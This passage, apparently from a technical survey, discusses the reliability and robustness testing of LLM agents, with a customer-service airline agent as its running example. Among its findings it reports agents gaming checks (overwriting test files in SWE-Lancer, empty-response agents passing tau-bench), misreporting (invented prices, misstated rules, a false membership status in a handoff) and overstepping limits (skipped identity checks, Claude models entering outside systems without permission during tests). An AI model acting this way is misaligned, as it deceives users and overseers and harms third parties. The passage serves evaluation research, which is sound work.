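Zhao applied the method to METR's two public data sets. Judging by the 95 percent confidence intervals, no model had a clearly falling hazard. In the older data set, comparisons between runs from different batches pointed to a rising hazard for all five frontier models. In the newer one, they did so for three of the five models with enough data. But when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed actual people, none of the ten frontier models in the newer data set had a clearly rising hazard.

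These results depend on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. For example, runs of the same task must be independent, and the mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length. Interpreting κ as a change in hazard during a task also requires a 10-minute task to behave like the first 10 minutes of a longer one. Otherwise, a κ above 1 may mean only that difficulty for AI grows faster than human working time.

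Ord's argument for falling hazards no longer holds, because the curves behind it fit constant or rising hazards equally well. The case for rising hazards is tentative, and METR's horizons cannot show whether an airline's agent is more likely to fail at step 50 than at step 5.

### Drift that levels off

Evidence about the size of deviations comes from conversations rather than task lengths. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a model's behavior moved from that of a stronger reference model, GPT-4.1. At each turn, both models received the same conversation, and the researchers compared the probabilities they gave to possible next words. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge further.

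In one test, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 models rewrote a text over eight turns. They had to keep to three bullet points, an academic tone and a word limit while the user increasingly asked for changes that conflicted with these requirements, such as adding a personal anecdote. In another test, the models played the customers in airline and retail conversations from τ-bench. The divergence fluctuated in both tests but did not keep growing.

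Dongre and colleagues explain this with a version of the deviation formula in which L is below 1. In this version, a force pulls the model back whenever it drifts, so the divergence settles around an equilibrium. To test this, they fitted a straight line to the change in divergence between consecutive turns as a function of current divergence. The slope, which equals L − 1, was negative for every model.

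A negative slope is weaker evidence of correction than it appears. For Llama 3.1 70B, the slope was −1.05, so L was close to zero and the divergence at one turn barely predicted the divergence at the next. Random fluctuations around a fixed average also produce a slope of −1, without any correction. The results therefore show that drift did not build up over these conversations, but they don't show that the models corrected it.

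In the τ-bench conversations, reminding the model of its goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average divergence by 6 to 12 percent. In the rewriting task, however, the estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 70B rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7.

Divergence can also stay stable while a conversation fails. Both models continue the same history, so if it already contains the wrong reservation number, both may repeat it and show no divergence. A constant divergence may also be unacceptable from the start. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B exceeded the word limit at turns 2 and 3, then met it again after a reminder. The conversations were short and the models are now old, so the study mainly refutes the idea that drift must always grow. It does not address the separate loss that occurs when a user gives instructions over several turns.

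### A million steps without a mistake

Developers can also design the system to prevent compounding. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model with 99.9 percent accuracy per move would make about a thousand mistakes.

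The MAKER system used a separate call to a language model for every move. The model received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, then accepted it. It discarded answers that were too long or had the wrong format, because these were more often wrong and tended to repeat the same mistakes.

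If a single answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case for voting, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^m),

where m is the required lead. This assumes independent answers and a p above 0.5. With p = 0.99 and a lead of 3, voting goes wrong about once in a million moves, which gives a 34 percent chance of solving the whole puzzle without a mistake. A lead of 4 raises the chance to 99 percent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step.

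MAKER solved the puzzle without error using GPT-4.1-mini, a small, inexpensive model even at the time. This result is consistent with pᵗ, because voting raises p so close to 1 that even a million steps rarely produce a mistake. The design also made self-conditioning unlikely, because each call contained only the previous move and the current position, which voting had already checked.

Voting helped much less in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, where a majority vote over Gemma3 12B's answers brought only a small improvement. One likely reason is that all the votes came from the same long conversation, so earlier mistakes could bias every answer in the same way. Keeping only the most recent turns helped more, but this works only if the model doesn't need the earlier ones.

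An airline could use part of the MAKER design. For example, its agent could generate a cancellation call several times and execute it only if the reservation numbers agree. Voting on messages is harder because many wordings are acceptable. Voting also can't correct a misunderstanding that every copy of the agent shares, such as the same wrong reading of a customer's ambiguous request. Meyerson and colleagues also gave the models the correct strategy, so their result shows that models can execute a very long plan, but not that they can devise one.

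### Where errors enter

Ordinary agents rarely have such a clean structure. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful starting assumption that the evidence does not confirm. In some studies, failures cluster at a particular stage of the task. In others, the same model does very well in most runs and fails completely in a few.

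Vending-Bench tests agents on running a simulated vending machine business. The more capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a pattern of mistakes and rarely recovered. These failures showed no clear connection to how full the model's context was. Because the agent corrects its errors in most runs and amplifies them in the rest, an average deviation over all runs would describe neither group well.

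In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of the error in 95 failed runs, mostly of multi-agent systems answering research questions. The median error entered 18 percent of the way through the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence against the error appeared before the final failure, such as a web page that contradicted an agent's assumption. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of those 68 runs.

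In 34 runs, the system responded to the problem, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but it never completely removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem. In the deviation formula, this is closer to L = 1 than to correction.

Wang and colleagues report that restoring the agent's memory to the moment before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would probably have repeated the error. They recommend checking the agent's beliefs against the environment and using independent judges that read the evidence the agent ignored.

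The early origins do not show that hazards fall later in a run. With a constant hazard of 10 percent per step over 30 steps, about half of the failing runs would still have gone wrong by step 7. The study recorded the earliest error that contributed to each failure, which favors early steps. It covered only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents make early errors and repair them. A language model annotated the runs, without a human check of its agreement. However, in the 88 runs that had an earlier human label, the model's chosen origin was within one step of that label 59 percent of the time.

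### From a tolerance per step to a guarantee for the run

A developer can turn a limit on the deviation at each step into a guarantee for the whole run, but the evidence needed depends on whether the agent can repair its mistakes.

If every mistake is final, the developer needs an upper limit h on the hazard at each step, which is the probability of a mistake among runs that have had none so far. The probability of failure over T steps is then at most Th. An airline that tolerates a 5 percent failure rate over 50 steps needs a hazard of at most 0.1 percent per step. The limit has to hold at step 50 as well as step 1, and under every permitted perturbation, such as a failed lookup or a customer who changes their mind.

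If the agent can repair its mistakes, the developer needs to know L, including in situations the agent reaches only after a mistake. Suppose a deviation of up to 0.2 is acceptable after 50 steps. Each step can then add a new error of about 0.02 if L is 0.9, but only 0.004 if L is 1 and 0.00017 if L is 1.1. When L is below 1, the same limit per step works for a run of any length.

This calculation works only if small deviations have small consequences. An error of one cent in a refund is minor, but one wrong digit in a reservation number can make the agent cancel a stranger's trip. An airline might therefore need a strict limit on the hazard for cancellations and refunds, while relying on the agent to correct misunderstandings that arise earlier in the conversation.

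Zhao suggests testing the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs and deliberately inserted errors, which could supply the missing evidence. For the airline agent, a tester could take one long request and stop it after 10, 20 and 40 steps. Many runs without inserted errors would show whether the hazard changes as the task continues. In a second set of runs, the tester would insert a mistake at step 5, such as the wrong reservation in the agent's notes, and keep everything else the same.

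If the agent makes more new mistakes after the inserted error than in the comparison runs, its earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. The tester would also record how often the agent returns to the right reservation, and whether it does so before canceling anything. An agent that reliably recovers in time can satisfy an end-state definition of robustness over long runs despite occasional errors. If the agent stays on the wrong reservation until the end, the airline has to prevent the first mistake or add a check before the cancellation.

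## Which changes should leave the result acceptable?

Before testing an agent, a tester has to choose the set Δ of changes that the agent must withstand. For a classifier, Δ can be all changes that keep the input within a chosen distance of the original. This doesn't work for a conversation, because a small change in wording can alter the task and everything that follows. The tester therefore has to list the changes in Δ and state what counts as an acceptable result for each.

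### Where the tester makes the change

A tester can edit a recorded conversation and let the model continue from there. In *MT-OSC*, for example, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) inserted repeated turns, fillers such as "Um" and remarks that were on topic but irrelevant to the task. Editing a fixed history isolates the effect of the inserted text, but the recorded participants can't react to what the agent does next.

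In a live run, the tester introduces one change, such as making a lookup time out, and the customer and the tools respond to whatever the agent does. The measured effect includes later questions, corrections and mistakes, as it would for real customers. But live runs differ even when the tester changes nothing. In one example from *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a simulated user expressed the same fact in 11 ways over 15 runs. The tester therefore has to compare success rates over many runs, as with invariance.

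The tester can also change how the simulated customer behaves throughout the run, for instance by having them reveal only one detail per message. The perturbation is then this pattern of behavior rather than any single message.

### One instruction, many turns

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested models with a user of this kind. They took 600 instructions from existing tests of programming, database queries, tool calls, arithmetic, table captions and document summaries, and split each one into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages.

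A second language model plays the user. It reveals at most one piece per turn, choosing the best match and rewording it to fit the conversation. The conversation ends when the model being tested answers correctly or the user has no pieces left to reveal.

Splitting an instruction changes its wording as well as its timing. To separate these effects, Laban and colleagues also presented all the pieces as a list in a single message. They ran 15 models ten times on each version. The models kept 95 percent of their performance on the original instructions when given the list, but performance fell by 39 percent on average when the pieces were spread over several turns, so the wording explains little of the drop. The stopping rule even favors the split version, because it lets a model make several attempts and only one has to be right.

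An average can fall because a model can no longer do certain tasks or because it does them less consistently. Let S₁, …, S_N be the scores, from 0 to 100, of N runs on the same instruction. Laban and colleagues compute three numbers and average each over all instructions:

- average performance = (S₁ + … + S_N) / N
- aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores
- unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

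Suppose a model averages 60 percent on ten tasks, each run ten times and scored as right or wrong. If it always solves six tasks and never solves the other four, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves nine tasks in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the last one, its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16 percent on average and raised unreliability by 112 percent. Most tasks were still within the models' abilities, but the scores of a good run and a bad run of the same task were now about 50 points apart. The unreliability measure is coarse for right-or-wrong tasks, since six successes in ten runs and eight in ten both give an unreliability of 100.

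Reducing the randomness in the models' word choice did not make split conversations reliable. At the lowest setting for both the model and the simulated user, GPT-4o's unreliability was still about 30 in split conversations, compared with 3 for complete instructions. One different word in an early turn can lead to a very different conversation. In the transcripts, models also answered before they had the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their earlier answers.

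The paper won an award at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The award committee discussed its use of dated models but considered its conclusions still relevant to the best models (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*). Later tests support this judgment, although researchers disagree about the cause.

### The intent-mismatch reply

Liu, Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (February 2026), using the four types of task that have a right answer. They also put the pieces of each instruction into a logical order. GPT-5.2's score still fell from over 90 percent to 48.5 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 94.7 to 60.8 percent.

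Liu and colleagues argue that the models can do the tasks as well as before but misunderstand what the user wants. They write the probability of a response R, given the conversation C, as

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C),

where the sum runs over everything the user might intend, I. The factor P(R | I) describes how well the model carries out a known task, and P(I | C) describes how well it infers the task from the conversation. On this view, splitting an instruction harms only the inference. If an airline customer writes "just the return flight", they may be correcting the agent or confirming its assumption. A model trained to be helpful will make a guess that suits the average user. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither larger models nor better training alone can close the gap, because the missing information is not in the conversation.

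Their remedy is a mediator, a separate model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the assistant to work from. The mediator follows rules that another model derived from failed conversations paired with successful single-message requests. It raised average performance by 20 to 24 points, which is between half and two thirds of the loss.

The argument about missing information holds for the early turns but not the last one. By then, the user has revealed every piece, and the models did well when they received the same pieces as a list. The mediator could also recover much of the performance only because the information was in the conversation. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that models trained on their own single-turn behavior largely closed the gap.

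Liu and colleagues also claim that all models lose about 60 percent of their performance, which would suggest a common cause. But the losses in the results they cite ranged from 34 to 50 percent, and 60 percent is roughly the share that the models kept.

Another result from Laban and colleagues is hard to explain by misunderstanding alone. At the end of a split conversation, the user repeated all the pieces in one message, so the model had a complete request. GPT-4o's performance rose from 59 to 77 percent, but it had reached 91 percent when the same list was the first message, so something in the earlier conversation was still lowering performance. The mediator experiment cannot rule this out, because the rewritten request also removes the assistant's earlier answers, which the mediator is instructed to ignore.

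### An equivalent input or a harder task?

The drop in score shows a lack of robustness if the split conversation is equivalent to the original input and the models lose track of the conversation. But if the user's fragments are ambiguous, the split conversation is a harder task, and even a robust model could be expected to score lower.

Once the user has revealed the last detail, the same answers are acceptable as for the complete instruction. Before then, the model can reasonably ask a question or give a provisional answer, but it should not present a guess as final. The template for whole runs allows for this difference because each perturbation δ has its own set of acceptable runs, A_δ. The template requires only that the agent still succeed often enough, even if the changed task is harder. The dispute therefore matters less for judging robustness than for choosing a fix, such as retraining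 the model or putting a mediator in front of it.

Early guesses are more serious for an airline than they were in these tests, where a wrong answer had no consequences. If a customer writes "Please cancel my Lisbon booking" and then adds in the next message "just the return flight", an agent that has already canceled both flights cannot fix the mistake by giving a better second answer.

### Changes that should alter the result

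If a test contains only changes that should not matter, an agent can pass it by ignoring what the user says after the first request. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having a simulated user propose the same change in two versions of a conversation. The user withdraws the proposal in one version and confirms it in the other. Only the confirmed proposal should change the answer.

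They built 414 tasks of this kind from Laban and colleagues' instructions and tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| What the user does | Correct answer | In one message | Over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the original task | Original | 91.7 | 55.4 |
| Also clarifies one requirement | Original | Not tested | 51.0 |
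| Proposes a change and withdraws it | Original | 84.2 | 47.4 |
| Proposes a change and confirms it | Revised | 85.1 | 49.9 |
| States the revised task directly | Revised | 90.9 | Not tested |

The revised tasks were about as easy as the original ones when the user stated them directly, so their difficulty does not explain the lower scores after a proposal. Most of the drop came from spreading the task over several turns, but even a clarification that changed nothing lowered scores by another 4 points.

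In 60 percent of the new errors after a withdrawn proposal, the answer contained the withdrawn content. Repeated withdrawn proposals reduced accuracy further. In four models, four withdrawn proposals lowered accuracy by 21 points on average, while four harmless clarifications lowered it by 8.

In the airline example, a customer might ask whether the agent could cancel for only one of two passengers and then say, "No, cancel for both." The end state should be the same as if the customer had never asked. Gupta's action metamorphic relations can express this requirement, and also the requirement that the end state differ if the customer confirms the change.

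### The model's own earlier replies

The running-sum experiments showed that a model's earlier mistakes can cause new ones. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested how much this effect contributes to the losses in split conversations.

They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages and replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged." The model then wrote a new final answer. Over 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7. The models had lost between 14 and 22 points when the instructions were split, so removing the replies recovered only a small part of the loss. In a smaller comparison, filler of the same length as the original replies had almost the same effect, so the shorter history alone does not explain the gain.

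The average effect was small, but the edit had large effects in both directions. On tasks with a right answer, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by 22 points for tool calls but fell by 13 points for programming, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program are useful.

Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone wrong. In 48 percent of those with right-or-wrong tasks, at least one of these edits led to a correct answer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each conversation had about six replies to edit. If chance alone turned 10 percent of replays into successes, about 47 percent of conversations would have at least one success in six attempts. When the researchers repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects, only 72 percent had the same kind of effect in all three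 runs, so chance did play some part. Replaying the conversations without any edit would show how much of the result is due to chance.

This design also keeps the user's messages fixed, so the experiment measures the effect of the replies for one sequence of user messages.

### Faulty information from four sources

*AgentPerturb* (October 2026) distinguishes four sources of information that an agent relies on: the user's request, the procedures it should follow, the context carried over from earlier work, and the descriptions of its tools. Information in each source can be missing, redundant or incorrect, which gives 12 combinations.

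The researchers applied all 12 to 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, and to 25 from Toolathlon, which covers work with ordinary software. They tested ten models from 2026. If C is a model's score without a change and P its score with one, the relative loss is

100 × (C − P) / C.

The average score fell 21.8 percent on APEX-Agents, from 70.3 to 55.0, and 26.4 percent on Toolathlon, from 25.0 to 18.4. These percentages are calculated from average scores, so models with high scores count more. Averaging the ten models' individual percentage losses gives almost the same result for APEX-Agents but 30 percent for Toolathlon.

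The losses of individual models are uncertain because each model attempted each unchanged task only once. Claude Opus 5 solved 8 of the 25 unchanged Toolathlon tasks (32 percent) and 28.3 percent of the changed ones, a relative loss of 11.6 percent. If it had solved one fewer unchanged task, it would have had no loss.

More capable models tended to lose less, but the link was weak and not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 4 percent on APEX-Agents and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 47 percent, though the two differ by one point on a general capability index. Which changes did the most harm also depended on the tasks. In the five models with detailed results, changes to procedures did the most damage on APEX-Agents, and missing information in the user's request did the most on Toolathlon.

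Small errors can lower an agent's success more than large ones. For the model Hunyuan-3-High, a false tool description lowered success by 21 points, while removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered it by about 5. Each figure comes from only about 20 tests. A tool with a false description still runs, so the agent doesn't get the error message that a call to a missing tool would produce.

A correct result may also take many more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) to reach. Hunyuan-3-High used 73 percent more tokens per successful run on average when its information was faulty. The median hardly changed, so a few very long runs caused the increase.

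The researchers also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a changed task after solving the original. In 27, the agent never mentioned a possible problem. In two it expressed a passing doubt, and in one it identified a problem but gave up without asking the user. It never raised the possibility that someone had altered its information. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a wrong value and continue with it. The audit covers only failures, and only those of the model with the largest loss on APEX-Agents, so it cannot show how often agents notice such problems and recover.

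### When the agent has to ask

Removing information can leave the correct result unchanged while making some ways of reaching it unacceptable. One *AgentPerturb* task is to calculate how much value an acquisition adds to the buyer. The answer is (X − Y) × Z, where X is the multiple of earnings at which the market values the buyer, Y is the multiple paid for the target company, and Z is the target's earnings. With X = 17.1, Y = 4.5 and Z = $466 million, the answer is $5,871.6 million.

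The researchers removed X from the notes the agent received. The agent should have noticed the gap, but it multiplied Y by Z and reported $2,097 million, the purchase price.

In cases like this, the expected answer stays the same, but the test now requires the agent to ask for the missing value before a simulated user supplies it. That requirement can be too strict. Here, 17.1 still appeared twice in a presentation the agent could open, so looking it up there would have been just as good. The acceptable set should include both asking for the value and looking it up, but not guessing.

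An end-state check alone can't exclude guesses, because some of them are right. If a customer with two bookings gives no reservation number, an agent that picks one at random will cancel the right one half the time. The airline needs a trajectory specification as well:

(¬cancel U identified) ∨ G ¬cancel,

where "identified" becomes true once the customer's words or their record leave only one possible booking. The table shows how other changes affect the original request to cancel reservation R17 for two passengers and refund it.

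| Change | Acceptable end state | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| The customer rewords the request | R17 canceled and refunded | Nothing different |
| The customer leaves out the reservation number | R17 canceled and refunded | Ask or check the record before canceling |
| The customer suggests canceling for one passenger, then withdraws the idea | R17 canceled and refunded | Ignore the withdrawn idea |
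| The customer decides to cancel for one passenger | One passenger canceled and refunded | Follow the new request |
| The reservation lookup fails once | R17 canceled and refunded | Try again |
| The reservation lookup keeps failing | No change to the booking | Explain the problem or pass the case to a colleague |

### Conditions for a fair perturbation

A failure counts against an agent only if the changed task is fair. In *AgentPerturb*, a language model that did not help write the changes checks that the goal is the same, at least one route to the expected result remains, only one source has changed, and the test still runs. The researchers reject and rewrite any change that fails a check.

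**The goal is the same.** If a change alters the goal but the test assumes it didn't, the test counts correct behavior as failure. One of *AgentPerturb*'s examples of incorrect information changes the target of a programming task from the "main" branch to the "release" branch. Unless another source mentions the main branch, an agent cannot know that the user meant something else.

A tester can check this condition more reliably by comparing results. For tool calls, Chen and colleagues required the original reference answer to pass the original check and fail the revised one, and the revised answer to do the reverse. For database queries, they discarded changes that did not affect the result. An airline could run a scripted correct solution for each version of a request and compare the final databases, which should be identical if the change is harmless and different if it alters the goal.

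**The task is still solvable.** A successful run proves this if it did not depend on a lucky guess. Another model's opinion is not proof. If every agent fails a changed task, a person should check whether it has a solution.

Laban and colleagues tested their split instructions before using them. Models had to achieve at least 80 percent of their original score when given the pieces as a list, and again when the pieces were shuffled. This shows that the pieces still contained the necessary information, although the threshold allows a considerable loss on any one instruction.

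A change can leave a task solvable but make it harder, and a comparison group can help detect this. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed only the names of an agent's available actions, not the descriptions of what they do. On a shopping test, AgentLM-14B, which had trained on recorded runs with the old names, fell from 61 percent to less than 5 percent. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, scored higher with the new names. This suggests that AgentLM had learned the names instead of what the actions do. But GPT-5-mini, also in the comparison group, fell from 36 to 1 percent when the new names were meaningless symbols, so the renaming may have made the task harder for some models.

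**Only one source has changed.** Software can confirm this by comparing the files before and after the edit, but one source can contain several errors. In one *AgentPerturb* run, the altered notes named a nonexistent directory and an unavailable search tool. These errors slowed the agent, but a different change in the same notes caused the wrong answer. The tester has to introduce such errors one at a time to learn which one causes the wrong answer.

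The APEX-Agents tasks also had no earlier conversation to alter, so a model generated one and then altered it. If the unchanged task has no conversation, comparing the two versions measures the effect of adding a conversation as well as the effect of the error in it.

In a live run, the tester also has to check the simulated user afterwards. Laban and colleagues inspected a sample of conversations by hand and found that the simulated user revealed exactly one piece of information in 96 percent of the messages they checked. They judged about 98 percent of the conversations valid overall. In the airline example, a simulated customer who gives the wrong reservation number makes a solvable task unsolvable, and that failure should not count against the agent.

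## Does checking outcomes solve the oracle problem?

A fair perturbation is of little use if the tester misjudges the run. A program can easily compare the final database with a target, but this comparison is reliable only if the target is correct and the database records everything that matters about the run. A reviewer can correct a wrong target, but if the database doesn't record identity checks, the comparison will miss that the agent skipped one even when the target is correct.

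### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, compiled a checklist of common faults and applied it to ten widely used agent benchmarks. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can succeed at its tasks exactly when it has the ability being tested. It has outcome validity if a run passes the check exactly when the agent has completed the task. In software testing terms, outcome validity requires a sound and complete oracle. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

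Some flaws made agents look better than they were, and others made them look worse. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, agents could overwrite the test files and score 100 percent without solving any tasks. In OSWorld, which tests computer use, some websites had changed since the benchmark's release, so one agent's measured success rate on browser tasks was 28 percentage points too low.

In 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns only empty responses passes all of these tasks. It scored 38 percent, higher than the 35 percent scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

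The database check is correct in these runs, since nothing should have changed. But the customer got no answer, and the agent didn't need to know the airline's rules to pass. Testers can expose the problem by reporting a separate score for tasks that require a change. Suppose an agent passes 30 of the 50 airline tasks, including all 19 in which the right result is no change. Its overall score is 60 percent, but it passed only 11 of the 31 tasks that require a change, or 35 percent.

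### Errors in the answer keys

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench by hand for *SABER* (2025). They found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

In one task, the target included a $150 compensation certificate for a delayed flight. The rules allow one only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither. In another task, the target listed two passengers under the wrong first names. In a third, a booking with no checked bags and one with three free bags were equally acceptable, but only the first matched the target.

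If the target is wrong, an exact comparison can fail an agent that correctly withholds the certificate and pass one that wrongly issues it. In at least three other tasks, the original target was an unchanged database, but the corrected target requires a cancellation, a changed flight or a new booking. Part of the do-nothing agent's score therefore probably came from wrong targets.

Cuadron and colleagues also judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions lacked necessary detail. For example, a simulated customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when there are two on file and the target accepts only one. They estimate that the faults in the airline tasks limited scores to about 70 percent.

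Correcting the tasks changed the models' ranking. On the original airline tasks, GPT-5 came last of three models with 45.3 percent, behind Qwen3-Thinking (49.3) and Claude Sonnet 4 (51.3). On the corrected tasks it came first with 78.9 percent, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 (72.1) and Qwen3-Thinking (58.5). Some of these gains may come from the clearer instructions, which also made the tasks easier.

Wrong targets can also hide a lack of robustness. Suppose that rewording the requests lowers an agent's true success rate from 80 to 60 percent on every kind of task. If correct behavior cannot match 30 percent of the targets, the measured rates are 56 and 42 percent, a drop of 14 points instead of 20.

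Developers have since repaired many of these faults. Cuadron and colleagues released a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified. Sierra's τ³-Bench includes corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks from outside audits and users. Rabanser and colleagues left out the 24 faulty airline tasks when they tested 15 models. Cuadron and colleagues had counted 31 airline tasks with underspecified instructions, so at least seven of the remaining 26 must originally have had this fault. Other benchmarks need similar maintenance. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests work on the command line, fixed 28 of 89 tasks, and most of the agents compared scored higher afterwards.

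End-state checks still require a person to work out the correct result, but only once per task. A program can then compare thousands of runs against that result. Each perturbation that should change the correct result needs a new one.

Reviewers can also miss errors that matter only when an agent does something unexpected. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a customer with a family emergency who wants to cancel a basic economy booking. The rules forbid cancelling the booking, changing the flight or adding insurance afterwards. GPT-5 correctly refused all three requests and offered a new booking for $186, which the rules allow. The simulated customer agreed but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking. The run passed because the database was unchanged. It would have failed if the agent had made the booking.

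### Successes that break the rules

Cao and colleagues focused on the opposite case, in which a run passes despite a violation, which they call a corrupt success. They ran three models four times on each airline and retail task, then had GPT-5 judge the full record of each run against six conditions. The agent had to follow the rules, describe them truthfully, report data accurately and do what it claimed to have done. It also had to respect the customer's wishes and answer their questions. A single violation disqualified the run.

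| Model | Tasks | Passed the benchmark | Also met all six conditions | Share of passes disqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |

These figures overstate how often agents reached the right result by forbidden means. Cao and colleagues read all 131 disqualified airline runs. In 50 of them, the agent broke a rule in its decisions or actions, for instance by offering compensation to an ineligible customer. The agent misstated the rules in 58 runs and gave false data, such as an invented price, in 37.

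False statements can still do serious harm. In one run, Kimi-K2-Thinking changed a booking correctly but told the customer that an 11 p.m. flight would leave at 5 p.m. In another, a customer falsely claimed to be a gold member. GPT-5 looked up the record, which showed a regular membership, but called the customer a gold member in its summary when it transferred the case to a human colleague. GPT-5 correctly left the database unchanged, but the colleague might have granted compensation because of the summary.

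Some disqualified runs may instead be evidence of an error in the target. Mistral-Large-3 passed one task after canceling a booking for a reason the rules do not accept. The final database could match the target only if the target included the same cancellation, so either the target or the judge was probably wrong.

The manual review confirmed about 94 to 95 percent of the disqualifications. It did not cover the runs the judge approved, so it gives no estimate of how many violations the judge missed.

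### How serious the violations were

In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) report an even higher rate of violations for an older model. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check each run against them. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect score on τ²-bench, 48 (83 percent) contained at least one procedural violation.

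Many of the violations were trivial. Sharma and colleagues counted 723 violations across all 140 Claude runs, including those that failed the benchmark. In 449 of these, the agent had only put text for the customer and a tool call in the same message, which the instructions forbid but which usually makes no difference to the customer. In one perfect-score run, the agent canceled two conflicting bookings as requested and then remarked that the itinerary now made more sense, which counted as a forbidden subjective comment. In the 83 percent figure, a run with one such remark counts the same as a run with a dangerous omission, so the figure is a poor measure of risk.

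Some violations were more serious. Seven times, o4-mini changed an account without first doing the required identity check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 never did this. Yet o4-mini had the best average score for following the required workflow, 80.6 out of 100 compared with 59.2 for Claude, probably because it never combined text with a tool call. A more dangerous agent can therefore score higher when the average includes many harmless faults.

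Newer models break fewer rules. Rabanser and colleagues looked for unauthorized changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and agents giving in to customers who tried to get around the rules. In Princeton's *Benchmark* results for the 26 remaining airline tasks, the three most accurate agents had no violations in 97 to 99 percent of runs, while the least compliant agent had none in 67 percent. These rates are much better than those Cao and colleagues reported, but they cover fewer kinds of violation and exclude the faulty tasks. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which a correct end-state check can usually detect too.

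### Effects outside the recorded state

An agent can also cause damage where the checker does not look. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had entered other organizations' systems without permission during its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three to a misconfigured test environment that let the models reach the internet. A checker that inspects only the test environment cannot detect a change on another organization's server.

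The transcripts contained evidence of what had happened, but someone still had to find it. Anthropic found the first three incidents through an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and staff found the fourth incident only when they examined these later.

Isolating the test environment prevents such damage but also limits what the test can measure. *SABER* (2026), a coding benchmark unrelated to the work of Cuadron and colleagues, evaluates both the agent's actions and the final state of the project. Because it simulates outside services, its results are weaker evidence of how an agent would affect real ones.

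### Adding history to the end state

Supporters of outcome checks can reply that if the environment logs every step, the log is part of the end state, and any rule about the path becomes a condition on the log. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport used a similar record in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (1991), a paper about proving that one program correctly implements another. They added a history variable, which records what has happened without affecting what the program does.

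For an agent, let s_T be the final database and h_T the log of all messages, actions and observations. For a trajectory specification φ, the verifier becomes

v(s₀, (s_T, h_T)) = 1 exactly when s_T is correct and h_T satisfies φ.

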